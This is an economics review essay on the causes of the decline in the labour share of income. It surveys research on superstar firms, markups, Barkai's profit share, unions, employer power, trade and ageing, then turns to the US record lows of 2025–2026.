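Both plants start with a labour share of 60%. A's then falls to 40% and B's rises to 80%. The unweighted average of the two is still 60%, but the industry's share has fallen to 48%. It would still be 60% if the plants had kept their original sizes, or if they had changed size but kept their original labour shares. The industry's share fell because A grew as its labour share fell, while B shrank as its labour share rose.

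Real factories behaved in much the same way. Among plants that operated throughout 1967–2012, the combined labour share fell by 22 points between 1982 and 2012. It would have fallen by four points if each plant had kept its 1982 weight, and risen by about five points if each had kept its 1982 labour share. Including plants that opened or closed changes little. The combined share then fell by 19 points, but would have fallen by one point if each plant's labour share had stayed at its starting value.

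This result fits poorly with the simplest superstar explanation, in which firms that already have low labour shares take over the market. The plants that drove the decline had ordinary labour shares when they began to grow. A plant in the lowest fifth of its industry by labour share had a nearly 60% chance of leaving that group within five years, and its share typically rebounded about as far as it had fallen. Kehrig and Vincent call such plants "shooting stars". Without the lowest fifth in each census year, manufacturing's labour share would have stayed near 75%.

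The French manufacturers that bought robots also began with ordinary labour shares and grew as those shares fell. New technology often has a high fixed cost, which a large firm can spread over more sales. Grossman and Oberfield describe a study by Danial Lashkari and co-authors, who found that larger French firms use more computer hardware and software per unit of output. In their model, cheaper computing moves sales towards large firms with low labour shares, but it also raises the labour share inside every firm. Between 1995 and 2007 the two effects offset each other, so cheaper computing did not reduce the French labour share.

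Kehrig and Vincent doubt that lower costs were the main force in the United States. The low-share plants paid about the same wages as similar plants in their state and industry, but produced about 2.8 times as much value added per worker as the others. Some of the difference came from prices. The census records the value and quantity of each product sold for part of their sample, which gives an average price. Low-share plants charged more than competitors making the same product, and their prices rose as their value added did. A plant that had only become more efficient would be expected to cut its prices. Kehrig and Vincent conclude that customers' preferences, such as for a new product or a popular brand, played a significant part, and find that these plants' owners spent more on advertising.

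The price evidence covers only products that the census can count in physical units, and a higher price may reflect better quality that the product codes do not capture. The evidence is good grounds for rejecting an explanation based only on cheaper production, but it does not show that competition weakened, because a firm with a popular new product can charge more even in an industry with many competitors.

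### How far have markups risen?

Nobody can observe a markup directly, because company accounts do not record the cost of producing one more unit. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger (2020) inferred markups from how much firms spend on inputs they can adjust quickly. If 1% more of such an input raises output by 0.8%, a firm without market power would spend 80% of its revenue on that input. A firm that spends only two-thirds has a markup of 0.80 ÷ 0.667 = 1.2.

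Grossman and Oberfield cite an estimate that the average markup of companies listed on American stock exchanges rose from 21% above cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The estimate uses the cost of goods sold reported in company accounts, which includes materials and some labour. Almost all of the rise came from firms whose markups were already among the highest.

A rise of that size would more than explain the decline in the labour share. If technology did not change and there were no fixed costs, it would reduce a labour share of 62% to 47%, while the American share fell by six or seven points between the 1980s and the 2010s. Karabarbounis calculates that, without fixed costs, a markup of 20% implies that economic profit takes 17% of income, and a markup of 60% implies 38%. Since labour receives about 60%, the higher markup would leave almost nothing for capital. Fixed costs could have absorbed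 much of this implied profit, but he cites evidence that average costs in the typical industry do not fall as output grows, as they would if fixed costs were large.

Several features of the method could exaggerate the rise:

- **Which costs count.** Over time, firms have reported less of their spending as cost of goods sold and more as selling, general and administrative expenses. Sales have stayed roughly constant relative to the two together. James Traina counted marketing and management as variable costs and found a much smaller rise in markups.
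- **How to average firms.** Suppose two firms each have costs of $100, and one sells its output for $110 and the other for $200. Together they sell $310 of goods that cost $200, a markup of 1.55. Weighting their individual markups by sales, as De Loecker and his co-authors did, gives 1.68, because a high markup also increases a firm's weight. Chris Edmond and co-authors found a much smaller increase when they weighted by costs.
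- **Revenue in place of output.** Company accounts record sales in dollars, not quantities. A firm adds a flexible input until the last dollar spent on it brings in one dollar of revenue, whatever its markup. The ratio of the revenue response to the spending share is then always one, and a ratio above one may show only that the firm cannot adjust the input freely.
- **Which input to use.** Labour and materials should give the same markup for the same firm. Raval found that the two sets of estimates follow opposite trends.

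Listed companies also account for only about 30% of economic activity. Karabarbounis still thinks that markups have risen, with important effects on the labour share, but finds the estimated size implausible. Using revenue in place of output is the most serious problem because the ratio may then not measure markups at all, whereas the choice of costs and weights affects only the size of the estimated rise.

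### Barkai's missing capital share

Another way to look for rising profits is to estimate what firms' capital costs them and subtract this, along with labour costs, from their value added. Barkai did this for the United States. Firms own most of their capital, so their accounts show no rent for it. He therefore used returns on corporate debt and shares to estimate the return that investors require, added depreciation, and multiplied the total by the value of the capital stock.

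Barkai found that the share of value added needed to pay for capital fell by 22% of its starting value between 1984 and 2014, while the share of pure profit rose by 13.5 percentage points. If returns to scale are constant, these figures imply that the average markup rose from 2% to 19%. Higher markups should produce this pattern, because they raise the profit share at the expense of both labour and capital.

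But the result depends heavily on the required return. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, pay of 60 and a capital stock worth 200:

| | High interest rate | Low interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Required return plus depreciation | 14% | 10% |
| Cost of capital | 28 | 20 |
| Pay | 60 | 60 |
| Left over | 12 | 20 |

A fall of four percentage points in the interest rate raises the measured profit share from 12% to 20%, even though the firms' income and payrolls are unchanged. American interest rates were unusually high in the early 1980s and fell for decades afterwards, so a calculation that starts in 1984 will show a rising measured profit share even if markups were steady, unless firms responded by spending more on capital.

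### Three readings of factorless income

Karabarbounis and Neiman (2019) call the remainder factorless income, because the accounts assign it to neither labour nor capital. They consider three explanations for it, which Grossman and Oberfield summarise.

Factorless income may be a return on capital that statisticians don't count, such as brands, staff training and ways of organising a business. Spending on such capital has been growing relative to output, so it could explain part of the recent increase in factorless income. It explains the earlier decades less well, because factorless income was higher before interest rates jumped around 1980 than it is today. Uncounted capital would have had to be plentiful in the 1960s, become scarce when interest rates rose and then become plentiful again.

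The remainder may instead be pure profit, as Barkai concluded. This explanation has the same problem, since markups would have had to start high, collapse and then climb for decades. Rognlie does not rule this out, but points out that the usual causes of higher markups, such as more concentrated industries, would not produce such sharp reversals. The collapse in profit should also have raised the labour share, but Karabarbounis and Neiman found no rise to match the jump in interest rates.

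The remaining explanation is an error in the estimated cost of capital. The interest rate investors earn on safe or widely traded assets may differ from the return a firm needs before it builds a factory, partly because the factory is riskier. If the gap varies over time, an estimate based on market rates will be too high when those rates spike and too low when they fall. The remainder would then move in the opposite direction to interest rates, as it did. Karabarbounis and Neiman found none of the three explanations fully satisfactory but thought this one was closest to the truth.

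Their argument weakens the claim that profits rose as much as Barkai estimated, though it does not show that markups were flat. Their own earlier work attributed about half of the global decline in the labour share to higher markups, which it estimated had risen by roughly six percentage points over four decades. That estimate relies on the stability of investment relative to income, because investment should have risen if capital's share had grown by as much as labour's fell. This evidence also depends on how well statisticians measure capital, but it does not require a precise estimate of the interest rate.

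### Efficient firms or weaker competition

Even if sales have moved to firms with high markups, the effect on workers depends on whether those firms won customers through lower costs or raised prices after buying rivals and keeping new ones out.

Autor and colleagues favour efficiency as the main explanation for rising concentration, because the industries that became more concentrated also had faster growth in productivity and patents. Walmart, for example, invested heavily in systems for tracking its stock and deliveries, an investment that arguably would not have been profitable for a smaller chain. They add that concentration also rose in Europe, where competition authorities have acted more aggressively against large firms. But the labour share held up much better in western Europe after 1995 than in the United States, so the comparison is less helpful for explaining the labour share.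 Either concentration matters less for the labour share than their account implies, or American firms used their position differently from European ones.

Concentration rises under both accounts, so it cannot by itself show which is right. In the earlier example of an industry divided between firms that use only labour and firms that use only machines, the labour share fell because customers switched to cheaper machine-made goods. If each group is a single firm, concentration rises too, even though Karabarbounis assumes that neither firm has any market power.

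The trend in concentration also depends on what counts as a market. The census groups firms by how they produce, so one industry may include products that customers never compare. Grossman and Oberfield cite a study that grouped products by what customers see as substitutes and found that American concentration has fallen since 1994. Another found that local concentration has fallen in many industries even as national concentration rose, because national chains entered towns that a few small firms had dominated. In manufacturing, national concentration is flat or falling once imports are counted.

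Grossman and Oberfield see the choice between technology and market power as partly false, since software that favours large firms may make them both more productive and better able to raise prices. A firm may also win its market through efficiency and later protect it by other means. Blaming weaker competition would require evidence that changes in antitrust enforcement raised profits or markups, and Grossman and Oberfield find very little research that makes this connection.

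## Unions, employer power and trade

Firms can also increase their profits by paying workers less, without raising prices. Workers may lose some of the profits they used to win through bargaining, or employers may gain the power to pay workers less than they add to revenue. Both lower the labour share, but they affect employment differently.

### Sharing profits and holding down pay

Suppose a workshop can hire up to five people. After the cost of materials, the first adds $42 an hour to revenue, the second $36, the third $30, the fourth $24 and the fifth $18. Equipment costs $12 an hour, and similar jobs nearby pay $20. The workshop hires four people, because the fifth would add less than $20. Together they add $132 an hour, and the owner keeps $40 after paying $80 in wages and $12 for equipment.

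If a union wins half of that profit for the four workers, each earns $25. If the union then disappears, pay falls back to $20, but the owner still wants to employ the same four people.

Now suppose the workshop is the only employer in town and must pay everyone the same wage. One person will work there for $11 an hour, two for $14, three for $17 and four for $20. A fourth worker would add $24 an hour in value and accept $20, but the other three would then also get $20 instead of $17. Hiring the fourth would therefore add $29 an hour to the payroll, more than the worker would bring in, so the workshop hires only three.

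| | People employed | Hourly pay | Income per hour | Labour share | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union wins half the profit | 4 | $25 | $132 | 76% | $20 |
| Similar jobs nearby pay $20 | 4 | $20 | $132 | 61% | $40 |
| Only employer in town | 3 | $17 | $108 | 47% | $45 |

This example assumes that the union bargains over jobs as well as pay. If the workshop had to pay $25 but could choose how many people to hire, it would hire only three, because a fourth would add only $24. Losing the union would then raise employment. Grossman and Oberfield note that when firms choose staffing freely, higher union wages raise the labour share only if the elasticity of substitution is below one, which most estimates suggest it is.

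### Fewer profits to share

Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *Declining worker power and American economic performance*, argue that American workers mainly lost their share of profits. No accounts record this share, so Stansbury and Summers infer it from pay. They treat as shared profit the extra pay that union members and employees of large companies or highly profitable industries have tended to earn compared with other workers. Suppose a bank pays its security guards $22 an hour and a contractor pays similar guards $17. The extra $5 counts as shared profit, and the bank's owners gain most of it if the bank hands the work to the contractor.

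All these pay premiums have shrunk since the early 1980s. Stansbury and Summers estimate that the loss is large enough to explain the entire fall in the American labour share over four decades. The industries where workers lost most also had the largest falls in the labour share and the largest gains in profitability. Stansbury and Summers blame weaker unions, lower inflation-adjusted minimum wages, pressure from shareholders to cut costs, outsourcing, import competition and the deregulation of industries such as transport.

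They prefer this explanation to rising markups because average unemployment and inflation fell after the 1980s. Rising markups should have increased both, since firms that charge more sell less and need fewer workers. A loss of worker power would reduce both, because each new employee becomes more profitable to hire and unemployed people have fewer well-paid jobs to hold out for. Unemployment also fell most in the industries where workers lost the most power.

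The inflation part of this argument is weaker than the unemployment part. A firm that raises its markup from 1.1 to 1.2 and keeps it there raises its price once, so markups push up inflation only while they are rising. A central bank can also offset the effect.

Stansbury and Summers point out in *Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power* that a decline in worker power could also explain some of the apparent rise in markups. Estimates of markups count all pay as a cost, so when a firm stops sharing its profit with workers, its measured costs fall and its measured markup rises, even though its prices stay the same.

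The estimate of how much profit workers have lost depends on what the pay premiums represent. If large companies once paid more because they hired more capable people, a smaller premium may only mean that they now hire differently. Even if the premiums were shared profit, workers may have lost bargaining power because of new technology.

### Unions

About a third of American private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s. According to Grossman and Oberfield, membership fell slowly until the mid-1970s and then faster, reaching 6% by 2019. The wage premium for union members was between 15% and 25% at its peak.

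If union members earn 20% more than other workers, the premium makes up about 6% of total pay when a third of workers are members, and about 1% when 6% are. At a labour share of 62%, this rough calculation implies that falling membership could have lowered the share by about three percentage points. The true effect may be larger, because some non-union firms match union contracts or raise pay to keep unions out. But membership fell over six decades, while almost all of the labour share's decline since the late 1980s came between 2001 and 2010.

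The best evidence that unions raise the labour share comes from before its decline. Grossman and Oberfield describe work by Henry Farber and co-authors, who compared American states from 1929 onwards and found higher labour shares where more workers were union members. They found the same pattern in the membership changes that followed the 1935 law protecting the right to organise and the wartime policy of promoting unions at defence contractors. Neither policy was a response to employers' technology, so this evidence is more convincing than a simple correlation.

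The evidence for recent decades is less clear. In *The decline of the US labor share*, Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin call support for falling union membership as an explanation "inconclusive". New technology may also have both weakened unions and reduced the labour share. If it raises what skilled workers can earn elsewhere, they have less reason to join a union with unskilled colleagues.

Other countries help test whether weaker unions lowered the labour share, because their unions weakened at different times or hardly at all. Karabarbounis finds that the proportion of employees with the right to bargain collectively fell by about seven percentage points in the average OECD country after the early 2000s. But the labour share also fell in Austria, Belgium, southern Europe and Scandinavia, where that proportion stayed high and fairly stable.

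This objection depends on his measure of the labour share. His figures include housing, whereas Gutiérrez and Piton's corrected business figures show no fall in western Europe after 1995 comparable with the American one. On their figures, the labour share held up better where collective bargaining remained stronger, which is consistent with the union explanation. Britain fits that explanation less well, because its unions lost members rapidly after 1979 but its labour share did not fall.

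Changes in law also provide some evidence that workers' bargaining power affects the labour share. Grossman and Oberfield cite research that found lasting shifts in the labour share after political upheavals that changed workers' rights, including the 1968 strikes in France and the 1974 revolution in Portugal. In Germany, the Hartz reforms of the 2000s reduced workers' bargaining power, and Karabarbounis thinks they accelerated the fall in the labour share before the financial crisis. Minimum wages show no such pattern. Over two decades, the labour share fell in Australia, France and the United States, where minimum wages fell relative to typical pay, and also in Canada, South Korea and Spain, where they rose.

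### Employers' power over pay

Many studies find that workers earn less where they have fewer employers to choose from. Grossman and Oberfield describe research by David Arnold, who found that mergers lowered pay when they left workers with fewer local employers. Among companies that sell to a national or world market, pay fell only where the merger made the local labour market more concentrated, so the merged firms' power over customers cannot explain the result. Hospital mergers also slowed wage growth for skilled staff, though less where unions were strong.

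However, employer power can explain a falling labour share only if it has grown. At least five studies find that local concentration of employment has fallen over recent decades, and another finds it stable or slightly higher.

Economists also estimate the markdown directly, by comparing what an extra worker adds to a plant's revenue with what the plant pays. Karabarbounis cites studies of American, Chinese and Indian businesses as evidence that employers' power is falling, and finds this plausible because the internet has made it easier to look for jobs. The American manufacturing study he cites, by Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein, supports him only in part, because it found that the markdown fell from the late 1970s until the early 2000s and then rose sharply. The later rise coincides with the fall in the labour share, so employers' power may have contributed to that fall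 in manufacturing. But markdown estimates share a weakness with markup estimates, because a plant that adopts labour-saving technology can look like one that has gained power over its workers.

### Production that moved abroad

Trade can lower the labour share if the work that moves abroad is more labour-intensive than the work that stays. Suppose an American shirt company earns $100 after paying for cloth. Sewing accounts for $40, of which $32 is pay, and design and selling account for $60, of which $30 is pay. The labour share is 62%. The company then closes its sewing rooms and buys the sewing abroad for $30. It now produces $70 of income in the United States and pays $30 to workers, so its labour share is 43%. If competition forces it to pass the whole $10 saving on to customers, the share is 50%. The national share falls by less if the people who sewed the shirts find other work.

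Elsby and colleagues tested this idea by comparing American industries. They measured an industry's import exposure as the increase in its value added that would be needed to meet all American demand without imports. Between 1993 and 2010, the share of income paid to employees fell most in the industries where exposure rose most. This was the only robust relationship they found. For example, the share did not fall more in industries whose equipment became relatively cheap.

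Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin estimated that rising import exposure could account for about 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points by which employees' share of business income had fallen. That estimate is probably too precise. Grossman and Oberfield point out that the measure doesn't distinguish imports from low-wage countries from other imports, and that firms may import more because of conditions in the American labour market. Comparing industries also misses the effect of trade on wages throughout the economy.

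Later studies disagree about whether Chinese competition reduced the American labour share. Christian vom Lehn measured each industry's exposure by China's exports to other rich countries, which do not depend on American conditions. He found that the labour share fell more where imports had grown more. Autor and colleagues, who developed the superstar-firm explanation, found no such link in their study of manufacturing.

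In theory, imports can either lower or raise the labour share. When a clothing company buys its sewing abroad, it cuts its payroll and may increase its profit. When a foreign rival sells cheaper shirts, the company loses profit as well as jobs, so its labour share can move either way. The estimated effect of Chinese imports may therefore depend on how far they replace parts of an industry's production and how far they compete with its finished goods.

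China may also have lowered the labour share by raising the price of raw materials. Castro Vincenzi and Kleinman, as summarised by Grossman and Oberfield, found that the fall was concentrated in American industries that buy a lot of materials and parts. An industry with an average change in the price of imported materials had a labour share 6.2 points lower than one with no change. Materials are hard to replace with labour or machines, so when their prices rise, firms spend more on them and have less income left to pay workers.

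The main objection to the trade explanation is that the labour share also fell in China and India. Standard trade theory predicts that it should have risen there as labour-intensive production moved in from the United States. Karabarbounis points out both this decline and the decline in American industries that trade little.

However, factories that count as labour-intensive in America may use more machinery than the local firms they replace. Grossman and Oberfield report that Chang Sun found that foreign multinationals use more capital than local firms and drive out the smaller, more labour-intensive ones. In his model, lower barriers to multinationals reduce the average country's labour share by 1.2 percentage points. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the effect is small and evidence from India conflicts with it. After India's reforms of the 1990s, manufacturers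 in industries that opened more to foreign investment, or that paid lower tariffs on equipment, had a higher ratio of labour's share to capital's.

Western Europe also imported more from China, but its manufacturing labour share stayed largely stable, which further weakens the case for trade as the main cause. Trade probably lowered the labour share in American manufacturing, but the evidence does not support attributing most of the national decline to it.

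### Older and better-educated workers

A more educated workforce can also lower the labour share by making capital more productive, as in the explanation based on slower growth. Elsby and colleagues calculated that the growth in college-educated labour in the United States between 1963 and 2008 could have lowered the share by about 13% of its starting value, about as much as it actually fell. But education rose steadily from the 1960s, so the labour share should have fallen steadily too, and it didn't.

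Ageing may reduce workers' bargaining power. Older people change jobs less often, so their employers face less pressure to match outside offers, and their pay can fall further below the value of what they produce. Grossman and Oberfield report that Glover and Short found the labour share fell more in industries whose workers had aged more, and estimated that ageing explains 59% of the American decline since 1980. However, a shrinking industry hires few young people, so its workforce may age because of the same troubles that reduce its labour share.

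Slower population growth can also affect the labour share through firms rather than workers. With fewer new workers, fewer firms start up, and older firms make up a larger part of the economy. Hugo Hopenhayn and co-authors argue that this lowers the labour share, because older firms tend to be larger and spend less of their revenue on labour.

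## Why the explanations add up to more than the decline

Economists have estimated that ageing explains 59% of the American decline in the labour share, imports about 85%, and lost bargaining power all of it. Together, these three causes would account for almost two and a half times the actual fall. Higher markups, which De Loecker and his co-authors think can explain the whole fall, and slower productivity growth, which explains at least half in one model, bring the total to almost four times. Grossman and Oberfield similarly found in their 2022 review that the published estimates easily sum to three or four times the actual decline.

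| Explanation | Estimate by | Size of the effect | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, as a proxy for automation | Autor and Salomons | 7 points | 19 countries, 1970–2007 |
| Cheaper investment goods | Karabarbounis and Neiman | About half | Corporations worldwide, 1975–2012 |
| Higher markups | De Loecker and co-authors | All | American listed companies, 1980–2016 |
| More concentrated industries | Barkai | Most | American industries |
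| Weaker bargaining power | Stansbury and Summers | All | United States, four decades |
| Imports | Elsby and colleagues | 3.3 of 3.9 points | American business, 1987–2011 |
| Dearer imported materials | Castro Vincenzi and Kleinman | 6.2 points | Average American industry, compared with one whose prices did not change |
| Multinationals | Sun | 1.2 points | Average country |
| Ageing | Glover and Short | 59% | United States since 1980 |
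| Slower productivity growth | Grossman and colleagues | Half to all | United States |
| Owners' pay reported as profit | Smith and colleagues | 1.6 of 5.0 points | American corporations, 1978–2017 |

The estimates cover different countries, years and measures, so any total is rough. Correcting for owners' pay makes the excess larger, because it leaves a smaller decline for the other causes to account for.

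### Several names for one event

Concentration, markups, robots and union membership all result from decisions by firms and workers, so something else must have changed them. Grossman and Oberfield complain that economists have identified many of these proximate causes but very few fundamental ones. If one fundamental cause moves several proximate ones together, economists will count its effect several times.

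Suppose an economy has two industries of equal size, and cheaper software is useful in only one of them.

| Change, percentage points | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Software spending, as a share of sales | +2 | 0 |
| Largest firms' share of sales | +10 | 0 |
| Union membership | −5 | 0 |
| Labour share | −6 | 0 |

Suppose an economy's labour share falls by three points. One economist compares industries' software spending, another their concentration and a third their union membership. Each finds that the chosen variable fits the decline perfectly and credits it with all three points, so their estimates add up to nine. Putting all three variables into one calculation would not separate their effects, because the variables always change together.

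The links between these explanations are less clear-cut in real industries, but they are plausible. Software that favours large firms can be measured as automation, concentration and higher markups, and cheaper communication makes it easier to move work abroad, which can weaken unions. To separate these influences, economists need a change in one that the others did not cause, such as the 1935 law that protected American unions.

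### What comparisons between firms leave out

Many of the estimates come from comparing firms, industries or regions. For example, if the labour share fell further in industries that bought more robots, a researcher can multiply that gap by the spread of robots to estimate the effect on the whole economy. But firms in one country hire from connected labour markets and borrow in the same capital market. A technology big enough to move the national labour share will probably also change wages or interest rates. These changes affect every industry, so a comparison between industries misses them.

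Grossman and Oberfield's hardest case is a technology that only makes workers more productive. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below one, a firm that adopts it spends less on labour relative to capital. The ratio of labour to capital spending is proportional to (W ÷ B)^(1−σ), where W is hourly pay and B is the work done per hour of labour.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the labour share is 60%, so firms spend $1.50 on labour for every $1 on capital. Workers then become 30% more productive in half the firms and 10% more productive in the other half. If wages stay the same, W ÷ B in the first group falls to 1 ÷ 1.3 = 0.77. That group's ratio of labour to capital spending falls to 1.5 × √0.77 = 1.32, which gives a labour share of 56.8%.

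| Labour share, % | Before | After, same wages | After, wages up 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with a 30% gain | 60.0 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Firms with a 10% gain | 60.0 | 58.9 | 61.0 |
| Average | 60.0 | 57.8 | 60.0 |

Competition will raise wages by about 20%, matching the average gain in productivity. Once that has happened and the return on capital is back at its old level, the average labour share returns to 60%.

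A researcher comparing the two groups would still find a labour share two points lower where productivity grew by 20 points more. Applying that ratio to the average productivity gain of 20% gives a national fall of two points, when the true fall is zero. The estimate is accurate for differences between firms but can't be used to calculate the change in the whole economy.

The offset is complete only for technology of this kind. In Grossman and Oberfield's general formula, higher wages raise the labour share if σ is below one and lower it if σ is above one. Suppose automation cuts costs by 1% at given wages. With a labour share of 60%, wages eventually rise by about 1.7% (1% ÷ 0.6), which adds about 0.2 percentage points back to the labour share if σ is 0.5. Automation can still lower the share, but by less than the comparison between firms suggests.

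This problem affects the largest estimate in the first table. Across industries, Autor and Salomons found a slope of −0.58 between productivity growth and the labour share. Grossman and Oberfield calculate that technology which only made workers more productive would give a slope of −0.54, if σ and the labour share are both about 0.65. The whole seven-point effect could therefore be compatible with no effect on the national share. But if σ is 0.8, the predicted slope is only −0.31. Their formula also describes the ratio of labour's share to capital's, which changes by almost three times as many percent as the labour share, so the match is much weaker if the −0.58 refers to the labour share alone.

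Comparisons between countries, such as Karabarbounis and Neiman's, suffer less from this problem because each country has its own wages.

### Forces that raise the share

Some developments since 1980 probably raised the labour share, but economists trying to explain a decline have little reason to study them, and journal editors may be less interested in them. If some forces lowered the share by nine points and others raised it by four, the net fall would be five points, and the downward forces together would explain 180% of it, even if every estimate were correct. Grossman and Oberfield suspect this bias in what gets studied but do not test for it, though models that include several causes at once do find forces pushing in opposite directions.

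### Four causes in one model

Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2022), in *The Decline of the Labor Share*, use data for the whole American economy rather than comparing firms. The data are quarterly figures for output, hourly wages, hours worked and corporate profits from 1983 to 2018. Their model, a vector autoregression, predicts each series from the past year's values of all four. They attribute the movements it does not predict to four causes, based on the direction each series has moved 16 quarters later.

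| Cause | Output | Wages | Hours | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers lose bargaining power | Up | Down | Up | Either |
| Automation | Up | Down | Down | Either |
| Markups fall | Up | Up | Either | Down |
| Equipment becomes cheaper or better | Up | Up | Either | Up |

Bergholt and colleagues derived these rules by simulating a growth model 10,000 times with different assumptions, including values of σ from 0.5 to 1.5. They set no rule for the labour share and calculate it afterwards from wages, hours and output, so the method does not assume in advance whether cheaper equipment lowers the share.

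They find that automation accounts for at least half of the variation in the labour share, and for over 80% of it in the short run. Markups are the second-largest factor and matter most after the financial crisis. Weaker bargaining power lowers the share at first but has no clear lasting effect. Cheaper equipment slightly raises the share, which implies a σ below one. Automation and markups still dominate when they require the model to behave as if σ were above one.

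The rules favour automation because they identify it by rising output with falling wages and hours, a combination that must lower the labour share. No other cause in the table guarantees a fall. The rules also count anything else with this pattern as automation, which Bergholt and colleagues acknowledge could include moving production abroad. But automation that raises wages, as it can when firms add enough capital, would count as better equipment. The rule for bargaining power assumes that hours rise when workers lose bargaining power, but hours can fall where employers hold down pay by hiring fewer people.

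Bergholt, Furlanetto and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Understanding the Transatlantic Divide in Labor Income Shares* that the earlier method does not model slow trends. It worked for the official American series because that series was fairly stable until late in the period. Their new model separates trends from cycles in annual data for 1960–2023, covering the United States and a group of Germany, France, Italy and Spain. The table shows changes as a percentage of the labour share itself, not in percentage points.

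| Percent change in the trend | Europe, 1961–80 | Europe, 1981–2000 | Europe, 2001–22 | US, 1961–80 | US, 1981–2000 | US, 2001–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market | +3.4 | −7.3 | −2.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| Labour-saving technology | −6.7 | −2.8 | +1.8 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −6.5 |
| Better capital | +1.6 | +0.9 | +0.1 | +1.6 | +1.7 | +1.1 |
| Markups | +2.4 | −1.1 | +1.2 | +1.6 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
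| Total | +0.8 | −10.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 | +0.1 | −4.9 |

In the United States after 2000, labour-saving technology alone would have lowered the labour share by about a third more than it fell, but other forces pushed the share up. In Europe before 1980, labour-saving technology lowered the share by 6.7%, but other forces more than offset this, and the share rose slightly.

The labour-saving category again includes both automation and trade. To separate them for the United States, the 2026 model uses the ratio of automation patents (as a share of all patents) to imports (as a share of GDP), which automation should raise and trade should lower. For 2001–14, the model attributes 5.0 of a 6.2% fall to automation and 0.7 to trade. But the ratio began rising around 2000, when the labour share started to drop, so the result depends heavily on how well patents and imports represent the two forces.

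The American result changes little under other measures of the labour share, but the European one is less secure. When Bergholt and colleagues leave out Spain, the labour market's effect in 1981–2000 shrinks from −7.3% to −2.9%, and labour-saving technology becomes the larger cause. The effect of labour-saving technology before 1980 ranges from −3.8% to −11.3%, depending on how freely they let the trends move. Its positive effect after 2000 is also odd, since firms rarely give up labour-saving methods, and this suggests that the category captures more than technology.

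### Two verdicts

Karabarbounis thinks the most plausible causes are technological, mainly because the labour share has fallen in so many different countries. In his account, information technology and automation lowered the cost of capital and changed the structure of product markets. Cheaper equipment and larger firms would then be partly results of the same change, and adding up their separate effects would count that change more than once. He accepts that economists have no strong consensus on the deeper causes.

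If labour markets lowered Europe's labour share before 2000 and technology lowered America's afterwards, similar falls can have different causes. That weakens Karabarbounis's argument, but the European result depends too much on Spain to refute it.

Grossman and Oberfield conclude that the cause is still unknown, despite more than 12,000 books, articles and papers in a decade. They do not reject technology as an explanation, but think nobody has shown what caused the overlapping changes or how far the national labour share would have fallen without them. Their verdict is closer to Karabarbounis's than it appears, because they are asking for proof while he is judging which cause is most plausible.

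In 2022 Grossman and Oberfield also argued that the labour share was unlikely to keep falling, because people respond to changes in it. Inventors gain most by saving on inputs that make up a large part of costs. If automation makes labour cheap, they have less reason to replace it and more reason to create new tasks for people. Education can have a similar effect. If better machines reduce capital's share, as they do when σ is below one, they also encourage people to study longer, which raises the return on capital again.

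Grossman and Oberfield's main evidence for forces that stabilise the labour share is that it stayed steady for more than a century while industries changed completely. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the early figures are poor and Elsby and colleagues found that the postwar stability was largely a coincidence. Grossman and Oberfield acknowledge that any model needs delicate conditions to keep the share exactly constant, and that the stabilising forces work too slowly to be easy to measure.

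In their VoxEU summary, Grossman and Oberfield took encouragement from the official share's recovery from about 56% in 2013 to 58% in 2020, though their review warned that the 2020 jump might be temporary. They also wrote that advances in computing and AI might favour capital more than earlier technology did, in which case higher wages would not fully restore the share. The official share has since fallen to a record low. That counts against their forecast, but invention and schooling could take decades to have their full effect.

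## The fall since the pandemic and whether it is an acceleration

The American labour share jumped in 2020, fell below its 2019 level within two years, and has repeatedly set record lows since late 2025. The simplest measure, employees' compensation as a share of gross domestic income, shows the whole path. The figures for 2021 to 2025 are BEA data from FRED. The 2020 figure adds wages and salaries (44.5%) to benefits and employers' contributions (10.0%).

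| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' compensation, % of gross domestic income | 53.3 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 51.7 | 51.5 | 51.4 | 50.9 | 49.6 |

The labour share's rise in 2020 was typical of a recession. In FRED data, the share of income going to wages and salaries fell by 1.8 percentage points between 2020 and 2022, and the share going to benefits and employers' contributions fell by 1.1 points. Benefits and contributions are less than a fifth of compensation but accounted for more than a third of the fall in compensation's share.

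Employees received 49.6% of US national income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year since 1929 in which they received less than half. The share in 1929 was 49.5%, but far more Americans were self-employed then, so total pay for work, including self-employment, was a larger part of income than the similar figures suggest.

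### Four record lows and their revisions

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the official labour share, which covers the nonfarm business sector, in its quarterly *Productivity and Costs* (2026). BLS has announced a record low for each of the last four quarters. Each announcement gives the percentage only for the latest quarter, but BLS also publishes an index for every quarter, with 2017 set to 100. In the 3 September release, unit labour costs were 124.0 and output prices 132.7, which gives a labour share index of 93.4. The share in that release was 52.8%, so an index of 100 corresponds to about 56.5%. The last column uses this ratio to convert the index on FRED as of 5 November into percentages.

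| Quarter | Percentage announced, with release date | Level implied by the index of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 53.8% (5 March) | 54.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 54.1% (May), 53.7% (4 June) | 54.0% |
| Q2 2026 | 52.9% (6 August), 52.8% (3 September) | 53.3% |
| Q3 2026 | 52.7% (8 December) | 53.0% |

In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announced that the labour share had fallen to a record low of 53.8% at the end of 2025. In May, Indeed Hiring Lab reported that the first estimate for early 2026, 54.1%, was the lowest since 1947. Both statements were correct when they were published, because BLS had raised its estimate for the end of 2025 in between.

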